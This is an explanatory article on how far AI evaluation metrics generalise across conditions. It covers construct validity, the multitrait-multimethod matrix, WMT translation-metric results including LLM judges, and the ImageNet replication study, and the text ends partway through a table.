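# How far an evaluation metric generalises across tasks, distributions and scenarios

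## What it means for a metric to cover a range of conditions

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns a system's behaviour or output into a score. The share of exam questions that a program answers correctly is a metric, and so is the average mark that readers give to a machine translation. Researchers in artificial intelligence use metrics to compare systems and judge whether a system is ready for some use. They usually check a new metric on a few tasks, and other people then apply it to languages, kinds of text and systems that the check did not include. Often nobody has tested whether a score still means the same thing in these new conditions.

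A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks together with the metric that scores them. GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, scores a system by whether its answer exactly matches the correct one. A construct is the property that a metric's makers want it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes GSM8K's construct as multi-step mathematical reasoning. A criterion is the independent standard against which researchers check a metric, such as expert judgement, a known truth or a later outcome. A proxy is a metric that stands in for a construct nobody can measure directly or cheaply. One common proxy for human judgement is the LLM judge, a large language model (a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce text) instructed to score another system's output.

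A condition is anything that can vary between uses of a metric, such as the task, the subject area, the language, the set of systems being compared, the scoring set-up or the scenario in which a system acts. A metric's coverage is the range of conditions in which researchers have shown that it tracks its construct, and this range is often narrower than users assume. Researchers establish coverage by evaluating the metric itself, which is called meta-evaluation. They usually do this by measuring how well its scores agree with a criterion.

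A reliable metric gives the same score each time someone repeats the measurement, while a valid one measures what it is meant to measure. A program that grades essays by counting words is reliable but not valid, because it gives an essay the same grade every time but measures only its length. Reliability can also differ between tasks with the same average score. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a set of language models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks. One task consists of word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether a logical argument is valid. The models' results were more consistent on any single table question than on any single logic question.

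NIST also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, even though new questions of the same kind are about the smallest possible change of condition.

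### Levels, rankings, differences and pass marks

When a metric is applied in a new condition, four things may carry over: the level of the scores, the ranking of the systems, the size of the differences between them, and the pass mark that separates acceptable from unacceptable. If every score keeps its exact meaning, all four carry over. Otherwise, some can carry over without the others. In an invented example, expert judges give three systems marks of 90, 80 and 70 in every condition, and 75 counts as good enough for use.

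| Condition | System A | System B | System C | What happens to the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 80 | 70 | It matches the experts |
| New language | 70 | 60 | 50 | Ranking and differences hold; levels drop, and all three systems now fail |
| Longer texts | 79 | 77 | 74 | Ranking and pass/fail decisions hold; gaps of 10 points shrink to 2 and 3 |
| Conversation | 80 | 90 | 70 | Pass/fail decisions hold; A and B change places |

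The example holds the experts' marks fixed because a lower score in a new condition can mean either that the systems do worse there or that the metric gives lower scores to work of the same quality. The scores alone don't show which, so evaluators have to measure the criterion again in the new condition.

How much a metric's failure to generalise matters depends on the decision. A buyer choosing between two systems needs only their ranking to hold across conditions, whereas a regulator setting a minimum score needs the scores themselves to hold. Hardt (2025) reports in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that model rankings on the large image dataset ImageNet transfer well to many other datasets, while accuracies do not replicate even between similar datasets.

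### How a correlation depends on the systems in the sample

Meta-evaluations mostly report agreement as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Three versions are in common use.

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when one plots the metric's scores against the criterion's. With x for the criterion, y for the metric, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, it is

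r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores. Kendall's correlation takes the number of pairs of systems that the metric and the criterion put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Ties need a small correction.

The choice can matter a great deal. Here are invented scores for five systems.

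| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 12 |
| Q | 70 | 66 |
| R | 72 | 65 |
| S | 74 | 68 |
| T | 76 | 63 |

Pearson's correlation over all five systems is about 0.99, but without system P, the weakest, it falls to about −0.37. System P lies so far from the rest that it supplies about 80% of the sum in the formula's numerator. Among the other four, the system that people like best gets the lowest metric score.

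| Systems included | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Without P | −0.37 | −0.40 | −0.33 |

The rank correlations give an earlier warning because they count system P as only one place below its neighbour. Four systems are still far too few to establish that the metric ranks good systems backwards. Removing P shrank the spread of quality from 66 points to 6 without increasing the metric's errors, so errors of the same size now obscure the real differences. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) warns of the same effect in tests of people, where a sample with a curtailed range depresses correlations. A correlation therefore describes a metric together with a particular set of systems. In this example, the evidence supports using the metric to catch a broken system, but not to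 pick the best of several good ones.

Correlations also omit information a user may need. A metric that scores everything exactly 20 points too low still has a Pearson correlation of 1 with the true scores. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations also ignore the size of differences between scores. None of these correlations tests whether a pass mark is accurate.

### Construct validity

In the example, the human scores were the standard. Many constructs have no standard that trustworthy, a problem psychologists faced long before AI researchers did. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test developers should investigate before publishing a test. Personality tests were the hard case because no observable outcome is identical to anxiety or hostility. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained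 the committee's main innovation, construct validity, the degree to which a test reflects the construct its users take it to measure.

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" proposes testing the interpretation of a score as one tests a scientific theory. The theory around a construct, called a nomological network, predicts what the score should and should not correlate with. In the paper's example, a test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. These near-zero correlations matter as much as the others because they make ambition an unlikely explanation.

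A criterion may turn out to be worse than the metric it was used to check. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because its readings roughly agreed with what felt hot or cold. It then proved more regular than touch, physicists worked out why mercury expands with heat, and touch stopped being the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same pattern in intelligence tests, which at first had to agree with teachers' opinions and were later used to question them. Human ratings of AI output may be a similarly provisional criterion.

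Cronbach and Meehl observed that a counsellor usually has to predict behaviour in situations where the test's correlations are unknown. The counsellor can then rely only on the construct the test is meant to measure, and how far that construct can be trusted depends on how varied the evidence for it is. Their example was Strong's Vocational Interest Blank, a questionnaire with a separate score for each occupation. College students with high engineering scores were mostly in engineering careers 19 years later. Cronbach and Meehl thought this was rather weak support for the other scores, since interests in art or management might settle later in life. If thirty of the scores had been confirmed in the same way, they would have had some confidence in the thirty-first.

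A metric is never valid in general. "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" states that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Validity is also a matter of degree. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity, then tentatively at least 36% of its reliable variation reflects creativity. The true share lies somewhere between 36% and 84%, and more studies could narrow that range.

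### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A correlation between two metrics cannot by itself show why they agree. Campbell and Fiske observed that every test combines a trait with a method, and that both affect the scores. Separating the two effects requires measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods. The multitrait-multimethod matrix tabulates all the resulting correlations.

Suppose researchers score a set of chatbots for factual accuracy and clarity, once with human raters and once with an LLM judge.

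| | Accuracy, human | Clarity, human | Accuracy, judge | Clarity, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, human | (.90) | | | |
| Clarity, human | .40 | (.88) | | |
| Accuracy, judge | .55 | .30 | (.95) | |
| Clarity, judge | .35 | .50 | .85 | (.94) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlation of each measure with a repetition of itself. Campbell and Fiske regarded reliability and validity as two regions of one scale. Both are agreement between ways of measuring the same trait, which are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity.

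They looked for four things in such a table. First, different methods of measuring the same construct should agree, which is called convergence. Here they correlate at .55 for accuracy and .50 for clarity. Second, these correlations should exceed those between measures that share neither construct nor method, and they do, since those are .35 and .30. Third, they should exceed the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method. The human ratings meet this requirement, with a correlation of .40 between accuracy and clarity, but the LLM judge fails badly, with a correlation of .85. Fourth, the constructs should show the same pattern of correlations under every method, but a table with only two constructs is too small to show this. The last three requirements concern discrimination, which means that measures of different constructs agree less than measures of the same one.

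The .85 agreement between the judge's accuracy and clarity scores is a method effect, meaning that it comes from a shared format or scoring procedure. The judge seems to form one overall impression of an answer and use it for both scores. Anyone who saw only the judge's scores could have concluded that accurate chatbots are nearly always clear.

Method effects this large are plausible. Campbell and Fiske reprinted a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another for courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The ratings of different traits correlated at .63 to .78, while a word-association test of the same four traits correlated with the matching ratings at only .10 to .16. Measures can also fail to distinguish one trait from another. In data from 1936, three subtests of "social intelligence" correlated with one another at .23 to .31 and with subtests of ordinary mental alertness at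 .29 to .48, which left no case for social intelligence as a separate ability.

Whether a skill belongs to the construct or the method depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. The ability to put an answer in a required format is part of what an instruction-following benchmark should measure, but it is a nuisance factor in a mathematics benchmark. Discriminant validity can also never be fully established, because showing that a measure of A differs from measures of B and C does not show that it differs from a measure of D. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this reasoning to fifty-six AI benchmarks.

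### Reading agreement and disagreement

Two metrics may agree because they track the same construct or because they share a method. Adding a metric with a different format or scorer helps distinguish these explanations. The two may also share an error unrelated to format, such as a wrong answer key or questions that leaked into the systems' training data. In the survey by Bean and colleagues, 42.6% of benchmarks took at least some of their items from existing benchmarks, so a flaw in one can easily reappear in another. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that many imperfect benchmarks of mathematics can together give a better estimate than any one of them. This holds for errors that are independent from benchmark to benchmark, but averaging does not remove an error common to all of them.

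One general ability may also lie behind both metrics. Kearns analysed language models' benchmark scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard. A standard factor analysis, which looks for a few abilities behind many test scores, produced one dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for model size. Larger models do better at most tasks, so scores on a mathematics benchmark and a reading benchmark can rise together even if the benchmarks measure different skills. Comparing models of similar size helps, but it risks removing real differences in ability, because size is part of what makes models able. Kearns's own statistical model instead uses size to help estimate abilities, and predicts scores from those abilities while allowing for measurement error. With this model, the dominant factor disappears and predictions improve for benchmarks outside the fitted data.

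Disagreement between metrics, or divergence, has at least as many explanations as agreement. One of the metrics may be wrong, but the correlation does not show which, so a third measure that uses another method is needed to tell. Both may also be noisy. In classical test theory, the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In the schoolchildren's data, the reliability for courtesy was .82 for the ratings and .28 for the word-association test, so the correlation could be at most about .48. The observed correlation was .13, so noise explains part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation, but probably not all of it.

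The construct may also have several parts that do not necessarily vary together. "Helpfulness" might mean thoroughness to one rater and brevity to another. Campbell and Fiske thought that a failure to converge could then help improve the concept rather than discredit the test. Scoring the parts separately can show whether they diverge. This explanation is also the easiest to abuse, since almost any failed metric can be said to measure some other aspect of its construct. Cronbach and Meehl therefore required new data whenever a researcher revises an interpretation after a failed prediction. They also noted that a badly designed experiment can cause the failure.

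### How often benchmark authors check validity

NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices to support the validity of AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The most detailed evidence comes from Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model cut those to 522, and 29 expert reviewers made the final selection and answered a long list of questions about each paper. For 46 randomly chosen papers, two reviewers worked separately, and their agreement beyond chance averaged .524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This agreement is moderate, so small differences between the review's percentages deserve little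 weight.

Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, though reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% drew all their items from data that happened to be at hand, and another 27.0% drew some of theirs that way. Only 16.0% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

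Of the papers, 53.4% presented some evidence of construct validity. This count is generous because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Comparisons with other benchmarks of similar constructs appeared in 35.2% of papers. The main text also reports that 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, but that percentage seems to combine the 23 papers listed in the appendix as making such a comparison with another 119 whose benchmarks reviewers marked as realistic in themselves. If so, only about one paper in twenty checked whether its scores held in conditions closer to real use.

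Overclaiming in the papers themselves appears to be less of a problem. Reviewers found the claims consistent with the stated definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. The review did not include benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it has no data on how later users interpret the scores.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors define the construct, keep other skills out of the score, sample tasks that represent the whole range, and state the limits of any data they reuse. They also recommend checking whether test questions have leaked into training data, comparing models with proper statistics, analysing errors, and arguing explicitly for the benchmark's validity. The advice on sampling bears most directly on coverage. For example, the AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's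 score on it would not predict performance on problems with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

The review applies the whole checklist to GSM8K and finds it a generally valid benchmark of grade-school mathematics, with two reservations. Models score much lower on a newly written set of similar questions, probably because the original questions had leaked into training data. The GSM8K paper also describes the benchmark's difficulty as partly a matter of "logical reasoning", which is broader than solving word problems, but it doesn't show how far skill at word problems extends to logical reasoning.

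## Translation metrics in new domains and languages

Researchers have an unusually long record of checking machine translation metrics against human judgement. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, asks human raters to judge translations and then measures how closely automatic metrics agree with them. WMT (2026) offers metric developers an archive of human judgements from every year since 2008. The languages, kinds of text and competing translation systems vary from year to year, so the record also shows how well a metric works under different conditions.

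### Three kinds of metric

The oldest kind of metric counts the overlap between a translation and a reference, which is a translation of the same text by a professional. BLEU compares sequences of one to four words. Let p₁ be the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on. Then

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4),

where B is a penalty that lowers the score of translations shorter than the reference.

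The BLEU formula does not take meaning into account. Suppose the reference is "the patient has a mild fever" and one system produces "the patient has a slight temperature". Four of its six words match, as do three of five two-word sequences, two of four three-word sequences and one of three four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU score of about 0.51. A second system produces "the patient has a mild headache", which is wrong but scores higher, at 0.76.

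chrF compares sequences of one to six characters instead of words, so a word with the wrong ending still earns partial credit. With P for the share of the translation's sequences found in the reference, and R for the share of the reference's sequences found in the translation, chrF = 5PR / (4P + R). This weighting makes missing content cost more than added content.

Trained metrics learn from human ratings of translations. COMET starts from a language model that converts text into vectors, lists of numbers that capture some of its meaning. The model produces one vector each for the source text, the translation and the reference (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*). A small neural network then computes a score from these vectors and combinations of them. Developers train the network to reduce the squared difference between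 its score and the human one. COMET-22, a common version, was trained mostly on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019. MetricX-25 is trained in a similar way, but uses a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, and ratings from 2015 to 2023.

Metrics such as BERTScore and YiSi-1 fall between these two kinds. They also compare vectors from a language model, but they use a fixed formula and are not trained on human ratings.

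An LLM judge also needs no ratings to train on. An evaluator gives a general-purpose language model the source text, the translation and written instructions, and asks for a score. The instructions can be very short. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, settled on a prompt that asks for a score for each passage, with no list of errors or reasons. They submit up to 20 passages at a time to save money.

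### Agreement per system and per segment

Most of the human ratings at WMT in 2025 came from error span annotation, in which raters mark the errors in a translation and then score it on a slider from 0 to 100, where 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect. For two language pairs, raters used multidimensional quality metrics (MQM), a scheme that computes the score from the errors, generally deducting one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

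A metric can agree with such ratings about systems or about segments, the individual passages of a test. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) measured agreement about systems with soft pairwise accuracy. For every pair of systems, they calculated how likely chance was to produce one system's lead over the other, once from the human scores (p^H) and once from the metric's scores (p^m). The metric's result is 1 minus the average of |p^H − p^m| over all pairs. If the human ratings rank system A above B with p = 0.02, a metric that also ranks A higher, with p = 0.30, scores 0.72 for that pair, and one that ranks B higher, with p = 0.95, scores 0.07. A metric with no information scores about 0.5 overall.

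The segment-level measure compares only translations of the same passage. A metric gets a point each time it ranks two translations in the same order as the human rater, or ties them where the rater did. Many metrics almost never give two translations the same score, so the procedure sets a threshold for each metric and treats smaller differences as ties. Both measures have a maximum of 1, but their values are not directly comparable.

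### A test on biomedical text

By 2022, trained metrics led WMT's comparisons. Freitag and colleagues, who organised that year's metrics task, advised researchers to stop using BLEU and wrote that "Neural fine-tuned metrics are not only better, but also robust to different domains." Their test covered news, social media, e-commerce and conversation. But WMT often keeps its domains from one year to the next, and trained metrics learn mainly from earlier WMT ratings. Zouhar and colleagues therefore asked whether the metrics were robust or had just been trained on similar text.

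The source texts were abstracts of biomedical papers, which shared less vocabulary with the four WMT domains than any of those domains shared with the others. The translations came from 21 systems entered in an earlier WMT biomedical task and covered 11 language pairs, counting each direction separately. Linguists with medical experience wrote new references, a second group marked errors in them, and other translators corrected them. Linguists then rated the systems' translations, producing about 25,000 judgements.

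COMET's correlations with human ratings on WMT text and on biomedical text are not directly comparable, because correlations depend on the sample and the two samples differed considerably. In the biomedical sample, 72% of segments had no errors, compared with 45% at WMT, but the biomedical segments with errors had worse ones. Zouhar and colleagues instead used the average Kendall correlation of three overlap metrics (BLEU, chrF and TER, which counts the edits needed to reach the reference) as a baseline, and measured how far each other metric's correlation exceeded it.

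Trained metrics beat this baseline by much less on biomedical text than on WMT text, and some fell below it. BERTScore and Prism, which use language models but no human ratings, showed no such loss. LLM judges also lost much of their advantage. However, nobody outside the companies that built the underlying models knows what text they were trained on, so it is unclear whether biomedical abstracts were new to them.

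Zouhar and colleagues state two assumptions that the comparison depends on. One is that the overlap metrics work equally well in both domains, since they have no parameters fitted to either. The other is that equal differences in Kendall's correlation mean equal differences in a metric's quality, which justifies subtracting the baseline. The first assumption looks doubtful because overlap metrics depend heavily on the reference, and the biomedical references had gone through an extra round of correction. If those references were better than WMT's, the baseline would have risen on biomedical text for reasons unrelated to domain, and the trained metrics' advantage would have shrunk even if the trained metrics worked as well as before.

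A second experiment avoids the problem by comparing only versions of COMET with different training data. In three language pairs, COMET trained on WMT ratings alone had a correlation of 0.287 with the biomedical judgements. Adding 1,000 biomedical judgements to its training data raised this to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. COMET's design can therefore handle biomedical text, but its original training data lacked suitable ratings. Some of the gain may come from learning how these raters mark errors, which would help less with other biomedical raters.

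Zouhar and colleagues also looked for the stage of training at which the weakness arises. COMET was weaker on biomedical text throughout WMT training, rather than starting out strong and declining as training went on. Training the underlying language model on additional biomedical text improved BERTScore but not COMET, which again suggests that the weakness comes from the ratings rather than the language model.

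COMET was still the best metric tested on biomedical text in absolute terms, so a researcher who followed the 2022 advice to use it would have chosen correctly. But its lead was smaller there, which contradicts the claim that the advantage carries over undiminished. The study covers only one new domain, and it measures only segment-level agreement because too few systems took part to compare their rankings.

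### WMT25

The 2025 task changed many conditions at once. It covered 16 language pairs, many of them new, including English to Bhojpuri and English to Maasai. The texts were news, short stories, social media posts and transcripts of speech, and a program selected the passages that looked hardest to translate. Segments were paragraphs instead of single sentences. Each language pair had about 20 translation systems, and Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic metrics and variants.

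The table gives average agreement over the 14 language pairs that had references. The last column repeats the system-level comparison with selected translation systems that were unlikely to have been optimised against metrics. TASER is a judge built on OpenAI's o3, which reasons step by step before answering.

| Metric | Kind | Uses reference | System level | Segment level | System level, selected systems |
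|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Overlap | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | Overlap | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | Trained | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Trained | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | No | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.840 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | No | 0.833 | 0.352 | 0.834 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 | 0.840 |
| TASER-No-Ref | LLM judge | No | 0.833 | 0.499 | 0.836 |

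GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement on which systems were better. On individual segments, YiSi-1 came first with 0.558, followed by chrF and BERTScore. None of these three was trained on human ratings, yet they finished ahead of every metric that was, the opposite of the result in recent WMT tasks. However, chrF led COMET-22 by only 0.015, so a cautious reading is that training on past ratings no longer gave any advantage.

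The best metric depends on the level partly because a system's score is an average over many segments, and random errors mostly cancel in an average. If a judge is off by 20 points in a random direction on each segment, its average over 400 segments is typically off by only 1 point. But if a metric consistently underrates one system's style by 3 points, averaging over more segments doesn't reduce the error. A noisy judge with little bias can therefore rank systems well and still score individual translations poorly.

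Noise cannot fully explain the LLM judges' weak results on segments, because several did worse than random numbers would have. Lavie and colleagues included a control metric that uses only the source text and so gives every translation of a passage the same score. It scored 0.193, which should be the share of pairs that the human rater tied. A metric that assigned random numbers would order about half of the other pairs correctly and score around 0.40. Claude 4 scored 0.352. Ties are the likely cause. A judge that scores in round numbers often gives two translations the same score, which counts as an error when the human rater saw a difference. The threshold in the procedure can create ties but cannot break them. Some of the judges' weakness on segments therefore probably comes from coarse scores, which a different prompt might fix.

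Access to the reference translation also affects segment-level scores. chrF only compares a translation with the reference, while the general-purpose judges were not given it. TASER scored 0.499 on segments without the reference and 0.549 with it, a difference of 0.050, which is most of the 0.065 gap between GPT-4.1 and chrF. The segment-level results therefore show that a crude comparison with a professional's translation can beat a sophisticated judge that has no reference, but not that counting characters is a better way to judge a translation than asking a language model.

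Which level matters depends on the decision the user has to make. A company picking a translation supplier needs agreement on systems, and GPT-4.1 would serve it well. A publisher deciding which passages need a human editor needs agreement on segments, where no metric did very well. Another control metric, which uses only the translation, without the source or reference, scored 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1.

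The size of a difference in metric score between two systems is harder to interpret than their order. Lavie and colleagues estimated that a system needs a lead of 3.0 BLEU points, on the usual scale of 0 to 100, for an 80% chance that human ratings also show a significant difference. A lead of only 0.87 points gave an 80% chance of statistical significance in BLEU itself, so an improvement can easily be significant in BLEU but not in human ratings. Many researchers treat even 0.5 points as meaningful. For COMET-22, whose scores usually lie between 0 and 1, the required leads were 0.017 for significance in human ratings and 0.0041 for significance in the metric itself.

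### Systems optimised against the metrics

Lavie and colleagues suggested several possible reasons why the overlap metrics did unexpectedly well. The source texts were deliberately difficult, the segments were longer and therefore fewer, and the wider range of languages made translation quality vary more. They did not test these reasons separately, and wrote that the result needs further analysis.

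The comparison was repeated with plain pairwise accuracy to check whether the original measure of agreement, soft pairwise accuracy, was responsible for the results. Soft pairwise accuracy was fairly new, and for technical reasons it averages segment scores even for BLEU and chrF, which properly compute a system's score from the whole text at once. Plain pairwise accuracy counts how many pairs of systems the metric and the human ratings put in the same order, and needs no averaging. The results barely changed, with chrF at 0.783 instead of 0.789 and COMET-22 at 0.701 instead of 0.709.

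The choice of translation systems made a much larger difference. Some developers train a system to raise its COMET score, or have it generate many candidate translations and keep the one a metric scores highest. COMET then overrates that system, as usually happens when a learned score is optimised, and gets comparisons with its rivals wrong. A few such systems can distort many comparisons. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, and if four have inflated scores, 70 of those pairs include at least one of them.

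When Lavie and colleagues restricted the comparison mainly to general-purpose language models and public translation services, COMET-22's system-level agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770. chrF, which few developers still optimise for, stayed about the same. COMET's deficit to chrF shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, so optimisation for COMET appears to account for most of the original deficit. The smaller set also differs from the full one in other ways, such as the type of system and the spread of quality, which may explain some of the change. GPT-4.1, at 0.840, remained well ahead of both metrics and about level with the other strong LLM judges.

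The way WMT chose systems for human rating probably made the problem worse. Human raters could not assess everything, so WMT used automatic metrics to help choose which systems they would rate. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favour systems that use metrics to select their output. Such systems would have been more likely to receive human ratings, and so to be included in the sample used to test the metrics.

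The mix of systems can affect the winner even when nobody has optimised anything. A translation can fail in adequacy, by changing the meaning, or in fluency, by reading badly. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, describe the balance between the two in a set of systems as

β = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_f²),

where σ_a and σ_f are the standard deviations of the systems' adequacy and fluency scores. If adequacy varies three times as much as fluency, β is 0.9 and the human ranking mostly reflects adequacy. A metric that is good at detecting changes of meaning will then look best. In a set of systems that all preserve the meaning but differ in style, the same metric could look mediocre.

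Shayegh and Kazemi found that this balance differs substantially between WMT datasets. A metric can therefore fall from first place to fifth between two years of WMT because the translation systems changed, even if the metric did not. They propose weighting the systems unequally, with the smallest changes that bring β to a value the evaluator chooses. They do not claim that any value is correct, because nobody knows the true distribution of translation systems. A hospital might reasonably choose a high β, since a fluent but false translation is the greater danger there.

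### Weak references and unfamiliar languages

Overlap metrics depend on the reference translation, whose quality varies between language pairs. In five of the WMT25 language pairs, human raters placed the reference clearly above every machine translation. In three others, it ranked around the middle, such as between 11th and 13th of 19 for English into Chinese. System-level agreement was lower in the second group than in the first, by 0.152 for chrF and 0.151 for BLEU, but by only 0.043 for COMET-22 and 0.030 for GPT-4.1. Three language pairs are a small sample, and they differ from the other five in more than their references, but a larger drop is to be expected for metrics that treat the reference as the correct answer. This result also adds to the doubt about using overlap metrics as a fixed baseline across domains.

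CometKiwi-22, a trained metric related to COMET, was among the best reference-free metrics in 2022. In 2025, its system-level agreement on the 14 language pairs with references was 0.526, little better than the 0.509 of the control metric that never sees the translation. On English into Italian and into Maasai, for which the metrics had no references, it reached 0.517, while GPT-4.1 reached 0.725. Leaving out the optimised systems raised CometKiwi-22's agreement on the 14 pairs only to 0.551, so the presence of those systems, which fits as an explanation for COMET-22, mostly fails to explain CometKiwi-22's low agreement.

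In some of the new languages, systems also made an error that was rare in earlier tests: they wrote in the wrong language or script. Systems asked for Egyptian Arabic often wrote standard Arabic, some wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and some produced a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri. Human raters scored many of these translations below 10 out of 100. The metrics used to select systems for human rating had shown no major problem.

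Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified translations with fewer than 10 points. They chose the best cut-off for each metric and reported F1, which combines the share of flagged translations that were bad with the share of bad translations that were flagged. For Serbian, a second human rater scored 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, Claude 4 73%, COMET-22 42% and chrF 17%. chrF's low score is odd, since text in the Latin alphabet should share almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference.

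For Egyptian Arabic, most metrics scored between 76% and 84%, but the control metric, which did not use the translation, also scored 76%. Flagging every translation as bad would produce the same score if about 61% of them were bad. The second human rater scored 98%. Most metrics did barely better than rejecting every translation, even when the cut-off was chosen using the correct answers.

LLM judges are also less reliable in some languages than in others. The company Cohere trained a translation model partly by rewarding it for high scores from an LLM judge. This improved some scores, especially for adequacy, but worsened translations into a few languages with little training data. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline to the judge's weakness in those languages, and they added another round of training to correct it.

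Their results also include an LLM judge and a trained metric that rank two translation systems in opposite orders. On the WMT26 test set, the language model Mistral Large 3 scored 81.6 and Google Translate 68.2 with GEMBA, a standard prompt for LLM judges. On an older test set, they scored 78.3 and 80.8 with a trained metric from the COMET family. The test sets contain different texts, so the reversal does not prove that the metrics would rank the same translations differently. It would still matter to anyone choosing between the two products based on a single published score.

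### WMT26

For the next evaluation task, WMT (2026) listed 21 language pairs, eleven of them new, including English into Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. Segments remained long. Where references existed, they were machine translations that people had corrected or texts that a program had generated and selected, whereas professionals had previously written them from scratch. Human raters now saw three translations side by side.

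The change of references affects how to interpret the 2025 result. A corrected machine translation keeps much of the original system's wording, so overlap metrics such as chrF and BLEU may favour systems whose output has similar wording. If these metrics did worse in 2026, the new references could explain it as well as a general weakness in the metrics.

Developers had little data to test their metrics on in advance. Garland and Berger tuned their judge on English-to-Chinese and English-to-German translation, then applied it to all 21 language pairs. For Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, they took 2,000 passages and damaged half with random omissions, insertions and punctuation errors to see whether the judge could distinguish the damaged passages from the intact ones. They admit to "the cardinal sin" of extrapolating from data that may not be representative. The artificial errors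 also only loosely resemble those of modern translation systems, which tend to produce fluent sentences with the wrong meaning.

It is unclear whether chrF again beat COMET-22 and the LLM judges on individual segments in 2026. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) gives the findings paper, again led by Lavie, the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". This suggests that small LLM judges did well, which fits the system-level results in *CompactQE* by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, where open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed with human ratings better than trained metrics did. However, the subtitle does not settle the segment-level question. WMT planned to run chrF, BLEU, COMET-22 and YiSi-1 as baselines again, alongside newer judges such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4, so the official scores would allow a direct comparison.

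## Image classifier accuracy on new test sets

Some translation metrics lost much of their agreement with human raters when the texts, languages and systems changed at WMT. By contrast, image classifiers ranked in almost the same order on new images, even though their accuracy, the share of images they label correctly, fell sharply. Later studies found that this pattern does not hold for all images or all kinds of model.

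### The ImageNet replication

By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years and might have tuned their models to the quirks of those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate images from a similar upload period on Flickr, the photo site ImageNet's makers had used. Paid workers saw grids of 48 images and picked those that showed a given class of object. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The grids also included original ImageNet images so that their selection frequencies could be estimated. For each class, Recht and colleagues drew ten new images with a mix of frequencies matching that of the originals, for a total of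 10,000, and removed mislabelled ones by hand.

Accuracy fell by about 10 to 14 points for most models.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
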